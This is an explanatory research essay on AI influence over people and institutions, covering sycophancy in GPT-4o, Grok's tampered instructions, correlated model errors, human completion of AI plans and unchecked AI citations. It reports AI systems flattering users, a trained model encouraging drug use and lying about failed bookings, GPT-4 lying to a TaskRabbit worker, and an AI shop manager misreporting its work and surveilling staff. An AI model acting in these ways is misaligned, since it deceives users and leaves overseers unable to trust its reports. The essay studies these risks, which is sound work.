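In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT for its users within about a day, which makes the episode a kind of natural experiment. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including an extra training reward for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

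OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the few users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users complained about the model's tone (The Decoder, 2025), and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

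The episode is incomplete as an experiment on influence because OpenAI described the model's replies but gave no figures for what users did. The company had run a better experiment before the release, an A/B test that compared users who had the update with users who didn't. But the test measured ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, and a chatbot that flatters people can do well on all three.

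A single edit to a chatbot's instructions can change its replies across many conversations, as happened with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the instructions behind Grok's replies on the social network X so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). The company then published Grok's instructions. The Decoder notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. In July xAI removed another directive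 after Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" (NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

Both companies could reverse the change everywhere at once, which nobody can do with a rumour, because their users were all talking to the same model. The change had spread everywhere at once for the same reason. But a company has to notice a problem before it can fix it, and these two were crude. An instruction that slightly slanted Grok's answers to relevant questions, without affecting its answers about unrelated topics such as baseball, might have lasted much longer. It's also unclear whether either episode changed what users believed.

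### How training on approval creates a tendency

OpenAI's thumbs-up signal was a new version of a common method. Companies show people pairs of replies and ask which is better, train a reward model to predict the choices, and then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a chatbot more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their analysis, training multiplies the probability of each reply by

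e^(β × reward)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose an untrained model would agree with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees to one that corrects the user. The standard formula for turning such choices into rewards gives agreement an advantage of ln(60/40), so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β, where β is how strongly training favours higher-reward replies. If β is 5, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.6 and the trained chatbot agrees about 66% of the time, so a mild preference among raters has become its usual behaviour. If the untrained model had agreed only once in a thousand times, the trained one would still agree less than 1% of the time, because this process strengthens a tendency the model already has.

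The example simplifies the theory by giving every reply of the same kind the same reward. But Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often did favour agreement, and they propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. Raters who slightly prefer agreement in individual replies can produce a model that flatters, even if none of them wants one.

Models can also become sycophantic before any training on ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, some from before that training. Even the earliest versions shifted their answers towards a claim in the question, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from someone unreliable. The habit of abandoning an answer because the user objects was largely absent from those versions but appeared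 in every later one. Changing how a company collects ratings might therefore stop its models from giving in to objections but not from shifting towards claims in the question. Models from different companies probably share this tendency to shift because they learn from similar text.

Training on approval can also make a model treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on ratings from simulated users in conversations of only one or two exchanges. The model learned to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they wanted that encouragement. It also learned to say that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, because users gave bad ratings when it mentioned the error.

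In one version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved properly with everyone else. Adding safety data to the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. The researchers had written clues about gullibility into these users' profiles, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, not what commercial chatbots do. It also shows that averages can hide correlated influence, because even if the model gave every susceptible user a harmful reply, only 2% of conversations would contain one.

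Newer evidence from a commercial developer suggests that better-designed rewards help only partly. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It did not reliably discourage replies with more potential to disempower the user, and sometimes scored them higher than the alternatives.

### Whether a second model gives a second opinion

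Asking another company's chatbot is a less independent check for bias than it looks, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote among 15 models was right less often than the best model alone (84.3% against 90.5%).

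Some of this agreement may be due more to the questions than to the models, because people also fall for tempting wrong answers. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on what one expects independent models to do.

Training on preferences seems to make the problem worse. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of small models choose between true and false answers and found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model, compared with 0.40 between different models. In one family of models, training on preferences raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. They convert correlations into an effective number of independent forecasters,

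N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

which is about 1.4 for ten copies of one model. The questions concerned popular misconceptions, which may have inflated the result. By the same formula, the million users in the earlier example, with their correlation of 0.01, would vary as much as 100 independent people.

Correlations between models' errors are much higher than 0.01. On 568 forecasting questions, Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But these aren't correlations between users' decisions, since a user can ignore the advice or combine it with other information. To look for signs that people were absorbing the models' errors, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers over the following months, but no more than one would expect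 if both were approaching the truth.

This result is only weakly reassuring. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models, which were far less accurate than they were. People with less expertise might follow the models more closely.

When people act on a model's output without changing it, its errors carry over into their decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. This shows that buying from different suppliers may not give applicants many independent chances. But competent human recruiters would also have rejected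 some of these people at every firm, so the simulation doesn't show that shared errors excluded all 20%.

Models also resemble each other when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time, and a large share of the replies compared time to a river. They also scored the similarity of replies to 100 open-ended questions like those users ask. For 79% of the questions, on average, a model's 50 replies had a mean similarity above 0.8, while pairs of replies to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

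Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that replies to the same question will always look more alike than replies to different ones. When they compared replies that answered the same question with different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. In their own sample, 80.5% of replies compared time to a river, though sharing that comparison doesn't push anyone to do anything. Neither study collected human answers, but Kim and colleagues cite separate work in which language models' creative answers were much more alike than people's.

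### Writing assistants that change opinions

Experiments with writing assistants show more directly that a model's leaning can shift its users' views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

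The participants mostly didn't realise that the AI was influencing them. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) drew on interviews with 19 people who had written with AI suggestions and on an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. It found that much of the work had become reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them. The writers still felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

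The experiments with slanted suggestions show that a shared direction would affect users, but not that ordinary assistants have one, because the researchers chose which side the assistant took. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, came closer to testing whether they do by using Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without giving them a side. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues. One of the models then wrote another version from the person's rating of the issue, their notes or their full paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but edited it only 23% of the time. About 10,000 readers then judged the paragraphs without knowing which ones a model had written.

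When the writers used AI, they came across as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic. No two models had significant effects in opposite directions on any measure, so switching suppliers would not have helped much. Most writers disliked seeming more extreme, but warning them didn't make them edit more. Instructing the model to preserve their stance didn't reduce the effect either.

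This is good evidence that several models share a tendency, but it concerns how writers appear to others, not what they believe. The extra confidence and optimism change how all writers appear in the same way, but the extra extremity has no single political direction, since it makes a supporter of rent controls seem keener on them and an opponent seem more hostile.

### From a shared tendency to a shared direction

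Sycophancy, like the extra extremity, moves people further in the direction they already lean. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100, and a chatbot that agrees with everyone moves each of them a fifth further from the midpoint. A person at 40 goes to 38 and a person at 60 goes to 62. An average of 50 stays at 50 while people move apart, but an average of 55 rises to 56, because the chatbot strengthens whatever most of its users already think.

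The experiments with approval and the records of real conversations both fit this pattern. The model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme they were. When Claude distorted beliefs, it mostly confirmed suspicions users already had. This would also help explain why the delusions in the chat logs led people towards such different goals. A chatbot that sends its users in different directions isn't leading them towards any one goal, though a more divided public may find it harder to agree on rules for AI.

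Some AI biases are the same for every user, and people can absorb them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI system with a known bias. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the system disagreed, and working with it increased their own bias. Everyone who used that system would have shifted in the same direction, but judging faces for a researcher is very different from deciding how to vote.

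The most important bias of this kind for human control would be one towards trusting AI. A chatbot that agrees with both a socialist and a conservative may push their views on taxes further apart while convincing each of them that it is unusually perceptive. Both may then use it more often and check its answers less, which would increase the effect of any other bias it has. They might also object to proposals to restrict or replace it.

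The push could also be weaker than this suggests. A sycophantic chatbot will agree with a user who says chatbots are unreliable. People who notice it flattering them may trust it less, as the complaints about GPT-4o suggest. Some growth in trust is also reasonable, because the models have become more accurate.

The evidence is indirect. Costello and colleagues' participants trusted AI more after it had argued for a conspiracy theory than after it had argued against one. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which users treated Claude as an authority. Most often these users cast it as an expert or mentor, though some called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. Among conversations that could have distorted a user's beliefs or actions, signs of actual distortion were more common when the user treated Claude as an authority. But some of these users may have been deferential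 before they started using Claude. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential has also grown, and Sharma and colleagues mention rising trust in AI as one of several possible explanations.

A company could measure the push directly by randomly giving users a more or a less sycophantic version of its chatbot for several months. It could then test how often each group followed bad advice, and ask whether they would accept the company withdrawing the model. OpenAI already divides users at random for A/B tests, so it has most of what this experiment needs. Complaints, which OpenAI partly relied on in April 2025, would be a poor measure because people who trust a chatbot too much are the least likely to complain about it.

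## Whether people complete plans that an AI system cannot finish itself

A user who trusts a chatbot too much to check its advice might also keep following its plan step by step, asking what to do next, long after the chatbot would have failed alone. A system with access to money could also hire people for the parts it can't do, who wouldn't need to trust it or care about the plan.

### A plan with forty steps

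Suppose a chatbot draws up a plan for its user to become chair of a housing cooperative, which will then sign a ten-year contract with the chatbot's maker. The plan has 40 steps, such as drafting a letter to the members or working out who is likely to vote. Each step takes the chatbot a few minutes and succeeds 90% of the time. If a single failure ruins the plan, its chance of success is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%.

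Now suppose the user notices nine failures in ten and has the chatbot try once more. A step succeeds if the first attempt works, or if it fails, the user notices and the second attempt works. The chance of that is

0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.981

and 0.981^40 is about 46%. The chatbot is no better at anything than it was before, but a plan that would almost certainly have failed now has nearly an even chance.

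The user who repairs the plan may also realise at some point that the contract is a bad idea, and stop. If there is a 5% chance of this at each step, the chance of finishing falls to (0.981 × 0.95)^40, or about 6%. If the chance were above roughly 8% per step, the plan would be less likely to succeed than if the chatbot had worked alone.

All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

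| What the user does | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5% |
| Notices one failure in five and never objects | 3% |
| Notices nine failures in ten and never objects | 46% |
| Notices nine in ten, with a 5% chance of objecting at every step | 6% |
| Notices nine in ten, with a 5% chance of objecting at the start and none later | 44% |

In the fourth row, the user reconsiders the aim at every step, while in the last row, anyone who objects does so before starting. Real users are probably closer to the last row, because people who dislike a plan's aim rarely begin it. This makes the veto much weaker than it first appears. But a user who never objects because they already wanted the contract is pursuing their own aim with the chatbot's help.

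How much the user shapes the plan also depends on the kind of repair it needs. Over 40 steps, this user catches three or four mistakes and asks again, which requires them to recognise a bad letter but not to understand the plan. If a rival candidate appears and the user has to decide how to respond, they start to set the plan's direction. A plan is therefore most likely to remain the system's own when its failures are easy to spot and trying again takes little effort.

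### Longer tasks in conversation

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, offer some evidence that people extend what an AI system can do. They compared Claude's success in November 2025 in the chat app and through the API, which companies' software uses to send requests. Users of the chat app reply, correct Claude and ask again, while the researchers could see only single requests and replies in the API data. Claude itself estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether it had succeeded.

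In the API data, success fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. The fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In the chat app, success fell more slowly, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours. Appel and colleagues suggest that conversation breaks a long task into smaller steps and lets the user correct the course after each one, which is the repair in the housing example. If this repair explained the whole difference, users would be making the task length at which Claude succeeds half the time about five times as long.

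People's help probably doesn't explain all of the difference in Claude's success between chat and API use. The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation, and users choose which tasks to bring. If they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail at, its measured success rate will be too high. The work also differs, since computing and mathematical tasks make up 52% of API use and 36% of chat. Some API requests may be fragments of longer jobs that are hard to judge on their own. And when Claude grades a conversation, it may count a wrong answer as a success because the user accepted it.

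Two other findings fit the idea that users correct some of Claude's mistakes. Claude estimated that users could have done 88% of the chat tasks without AI, so most users presumably knew enough to recognise a mistake. Anthropic (2026) reported in the index's March edition that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about four percentage points more often than newer users, after controlling for task, model and country. They also went back and forth with Claude more and handed over whole tasks less often. They may have learned how to correct Claude, although people who got poor results may have stopped using it.

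### Novices in a laboratory

In a randomised trial, researchers choose the tasks, so users can't avoid those at which AI is likely to fail. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through a set of biology tasks without human guidance. A random half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other half had only the internet. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

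The trial addressed the worry that AI models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did tend to get further, and its completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so they could not rule out that AI slightly reduced the chance of success.

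The participants with AI thought it less helpful at the end than near the beginning, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The models made technical mistakes, which are hard for novices to catch. This is like the second row of the table, where a user who notices only one failure in five barely improves the plan's chances. Models have improved a great deal since the trial, so it is a poor guide to what novices could do with the best ones now. It is more informative about short-horizon systems, because the leading models of mid-2025 were still short-horizon systems themselves.

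A person using an AI system can even make its results worse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study in which novices worked at a computer on biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

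Together, these studies suggest that people help an AI system achieve more than it could alone when they know enough to spot its mistakes. People who know little about the subject are the most likely to follow a chatbot's plan without question, but they are also the least able to fix the plan when it goes wrong.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In 2023, GPT-4 enlisted a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to help it get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out software. It did so partly by falsely claiming to have impaired vision. This is the best-known story of an AI system recruiting a person, and many people took it as a sign that AI could already get people to work for it.

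The record kept by the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that ran the test, shows that the researchers did much more of the work than this suggests. They set the task, supplied the TaskRabbit account and did the browsing that GPT-4 asked for. They also supplied a debit card with a balance of $250, according to the essay *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*. At first, the only task was to get a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves these puzzles, and send back the login details.

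When GPT-4 then tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced this idea with a note that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 returned to the chat and asked for help again. So the researchers supplied the goal and the money, and at this point they also corrected the plan.

GPT-4 supplied the messages, including the false one about its eyesight. This is still a concern because workers can decline jobs from clients they don't trust, and a single lie, which takes no long-range planning, can remove their reason to decline. But a worker who had learned the truth about the client would still have known nothing about the job's purpose.

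### A marketplace for hiring people

AI agents can now hire people without a researcher browsing the web for them. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. By the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026).

The site offers far less work than these sign-ups suggest. In April, Daily Friend (2026) found about 700,000 people registered and 11,000 tasks on offer, or one task for every 64 people. The last published count of completed tasks was 5,500, in February. A reporter for Ars Technica earned nothing in two days on the site (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). Artificial Studio (2026), a software company's blog, says that the German newspaper Die Zeit found no completed jobs and 400,000 fake profiles.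 This second-hand account contradicts the platform's own figures, but the platform has an incentive to appear busy. Anywhere from a handful to several thousand people could have actually worked for an AI agent through the site.

Some of the tasks also look like publicity. Semafor reports advertisements for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton at $100 an hour. *Rent a human*, an article in heise online, suggests that the nonsensical tasks are probably meant to feed the excitement about AI agents, and notes that people post requests as well as agents.

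Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 of the site's tasks and found that 99 had come through channels meant for software. Even these may not have begun with a decision by an AI system, since a person can write a short program that posts a job. They also identified six kinds of abuse, including credential fraud and impersonation. These crimes are old, and human clients can commission them too, but the site gives software a quick way to find someone to do the physical part.

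The most convincing example is a modest one from Semafor. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person, who delivered more. The agent chose this errand, but the convention itself was presumably the organisers' idea, and JURIST notes that agents on the site usually work for a company or a developer.

### Shops with AI managers

The company Andon Labs has tested AI systems on more than one-off errands by having them run businesses, starting with vending machines. In Project Vend, which it ran with Anthropic, the system was instructed to make a profit and told that people at Andon Labs would restock the machine for an hourly fee.

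In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. The owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised for staff, held interviews with its camera off and hired two people. One of them told Moneywise that he had been wary because of recruitment scams but came away impressed and "a little jarred". Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles the stock and the prices, while the staff greet customers and fill the shelves.

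One of the founders told Moneywise that the shop's main aim was to show that AI can hire and manage people, so that the public could decide whether it wants this. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). Workers therefore don't depend on Luna for their pay, which makes it easier for them to refuse its instructions than it would be if the AI really controlled the money.

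Luna mixed up work schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), Luna also misreported what it had done, monitored employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm provides the clearest example of people repairing an AI system's plan. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how the AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf to show customers its strangest purchases.

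The baristas caught errors that the AI manager could not have caught alone, because they knew what the kitchen could do and it didn't. Running a café is a good aim, so they had no reason to object to it. The café therefore shows people correcting an AI system's plan, but it doesn't test whether they would refuse to carry out a plan whose aim they objected to.

### What workers know of the plan

The baristas could also see the whole plan because a café's purpose is obvious, while someone who delivers one parcel for an agent can't. In the housing example, the chatbot could hire 40 strangers to do one step each, such as printing leaflets or collecting addresses, and none of them would hear about the ten-year contract.

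Splitting the work among strangers would weaken the veto. If each stranger had a 0.5% chance of seeing that the aim was wrong, instead of the user's 5%, and was just as good at noticing failures, the plan's chance of success would rise from 6% to 38%. But strangers would miss failures that only somebody who knows the background would see, such as a leaflet with the wrong date for the members' meeting. If they noticed half the failures instead of nine in ten, the chance of success would drop to between 8% and 9%, hardly better than the 6% with a single user. Splitting works best when each piece is easy to check without context. For example, RentAHuman's workers can prove that they have finished a job by sending a photograph.

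A short-horizon system would also need a person to coordinate the 40 strangers, and that person would see most of the plan. Dividing the work would then leave the coordinator, rather than the workers, able to stop the plan. This is a weak safeguard if the coordinator is the chatbot's most devoted user.

A worker can still refuse a step that is plainly harmful in itself. In July 2026, during a British government test described in AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to win over a software maintainer, but vigilant people stopped the attempt. Most steps of a plan to gain influence would look innocent, such as printing leaflets for an election, and these are harder to refuse.

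### Who supplied the goal

In the recruitment cases, people set the overall goals. Researchers wanted to see whether GPT-4 could obtain an account, organisers wanted a convention, and Andon Labs wanted profitable shops. The systems chose intermediate steps, such as whom to hire or what to order. Some Claude users sent its scripts word for word, but the goal was usually theirs too, since they already wanted to contact a partner or a relative. The missions that Gemini allegedly set for Jonathan Gavalas are the main exception.

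This pattern supports the view that when people carry out long plans with a short-horizon system, the plans are their own. The support is weaker than it seems because nearly all of these cases were tests or demonstrations, and whoever sets up a test has to give the system something to do. If a chatbot had gradually shaped what its user wanted, the user would report that the goal was their own and, unlike in these cases, there would be no written instruction to show otherwise.

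### When nobody reads the steps

The arithmetic applies only if the user looks at each step, and people are doing this less. Anthropic (2026) reported in the index's June edition that in its chat and Cowork apps, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its tool for programmers, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Each round gives the user a chance to notice that the article has become something they didn't intend, whereas a user who types one prompt can only accept or reject the result.

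Anthropic's staff can no longer read everything their agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading all of their agents' output would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

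Someone who stops reading the system's outputs can no longer veto its steps, but also stops repairing its mistakes. Without those repairs, the housing plan's chance of success falls back to 1.5% if the system succeeds at 90% of steps, but is 82% if it succeeds at 99.5%. Inattention is therefore most dangerous with reliable systems. A short-horizon system needs somebody to pay attention throughout a long plan, and that person has many chances to see where the plan is heading.

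Software can sometimes find faults in place of the user. A program that tested each result and requested another attempt whenever it found a fault could raise the chance of success to 46%, just as the user did, and it would never object to the aim. This works for steps that a program can check, such as whether code runs or a payment has arrived. A program could not check whether a letter had persuaded the members of a housing cooperative, at least until they voted.

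## Whether institutions check the AI advice they use

Courts, ministries and police forces pay people to read documents before anyone acts on them, so they should catch a bad one sooner than a housing cooperative, which might learn that a letter was bad only when its members vote. The view that short-horizon systems leave people in charge depends partly on these readers. A chatbot that misleads one official has much less influence if the official's colleagues notice, but in several cases from 2025 and 2026 the colleagues did not notice.

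### How advice becomes a decision

Institutions rarely give a chatbot formal authority. More often, an official asks it for a draft, a summary or a ranking, a busy colleague looks over the result, and someone senior signs it. Suppose a city receives 200 bids for a contract to cook school meals. A chatbot summarizes each bid in a paragraph and ranks them all. An official reads the top five in full, and the director chooses one. If the chatbot misread the best bid and ranked it 30th, neither of them will open it, however careful they are. This can happen without any long-term planning by the chatbot, which writes each summary in seconds.

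Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. The director can discover a bad recommendation by reading the winning bid, but would have to read the other 195 to find a better one that had been left out. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes the same difficulty for an official who asks a chatbot to summarize a complex policy area, because the chatbot selects what the official sees.

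In 2025, staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used ChatGPT to sort humanities grants. For each grant, they asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They requested a yes or no and an explanation, in under 120 characters total, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. The chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities signed the termination notices, which covered more than $100 million. A federal judge later ruled the terminations unlawful, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*.

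People chose the aim here, and ChatGPT only decided what counted as related "at all". A summary in Ground News' *Elon Musk-Backed DOGE 'Blatantly Used' ChatGPT and DEI, LGBTQ Keywords*, credited to the Chronicle of Higher Education, says the administration ended 97% of the agency's grants. If so, very few grants survived, and ChatGPT's answers may have served more to justify the cuts than to choose them.

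Adding readers helps only if they check the document carefully. Suppose three people read a document in turn, and each independently has a 60% chance of noticing a particular error. The chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. But the second and third readers may assume that the first has done the checking. If that lowers their chance of noticing the error to 10% each, the chance that all three miss it rises to 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 32%, even though all three still sign the document.

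### Leaders and an AI "minister"

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told local media that he used ChatGPT to brainstorm and to get a "second opinion" on how to run the country (Min, 2025, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). He drew criticism, though a prime minister with a staff of advisers can at least compare its answers with theirs. His remarks don't show whether an answer ever changed a decision.

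AlgorithmWatch's guidelines, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (2026), also cover parties that use chatbots to develop their positions and lawmakers who use them to draft legislation. Parliament can debate the resulting bill but is less likely to debate alternatives the chatbot never suggested.

Albania went further in September 2025, when its prime minister named an AI system, Diella, "minister" for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Prosecutors have since opened a major investigation into the state agency that developed Diella, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere*, which relays work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. If the allegations are true, the public lost control to officials,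 not software. Diella would still have helped them, because people may look less closely at a tender if they believe a neutral machine is in charge of it.

### Errors that got past several readers

In October 2025 an English force, West Midlands Police, advised Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. The force's written report of 24 October cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023 that never took place. The chief constable said that the force had not used AI for the report. But *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter by the chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke (2026), reports that another interviewee said the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot.

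The force had a unit for checking intelligence, but some of the report's material bypassed it. Cooke also found that the force had presented its case so emphatically that the group had little choice but to accept it. The Sunday Times raised doubts about the report after talking to the Dutch police, who had dealt with Maccabi's fans in Amsterdam a year earlier.

The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because the group had made that decision on 16 October, eight days before it received the report. However, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) refers to confidential evidence that some of the force's main claims about the disorder in Amsterdam also came from Copilot. The force's view of that disorder was the "tipping point" for its recommendation. Cooke and the committee both concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's judgment, so Copilot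 probably helped officers defend a view they were already inclined to take. The committee found that the officers had failed to do "even basic due diligence".

In the US state of Georgia, AI-generated errors reached a judge's ruling in a murder case. A prosecutor used AI to draft her brief opposing a new trial for Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years, and a proposed order for the judge to sign. She didn't check the citations. The trial judge signed the order as drafted, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Writing for the state's Supreme Court in *Payne v. State*, Justice Land (2026) counted nine citations in the order to cases that did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for.

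The Supreme Court questioned the prosecutor about the cited cases in March 2026, and she replied that she did not believe her draft had contained them. In May the court cancelled the order, suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, and barred both sides from writing the replacement. It did not rule on whether Payne deserved a new trial. For eight months, a ruling against Payne had rested partly on cases that nobody had looked up.

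The American health department may have made a similar mistake. On 19 August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* blocked the department's new policy on grants for preventing teenage pregnancy while the case continues. Officials had backed the policy's requirements with studies that appear not to exist, according to HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026). Cooper called such citations "a hallmark" of AI, according to Common Dreams, but this doesn't prove that the department used it.

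Governments also buy advice from consultants who use AI. In 2025 Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a review of how it penalises welfare recipients. The government had already published the review when an academic at the University of Sydney noticed that some of its references were invented. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and refunded part of the fee, but said the review's recommendations still stood. In June 2026, Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI* described similar errors in a report by another large consultancy. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, warned that invented citations were becoming more common.

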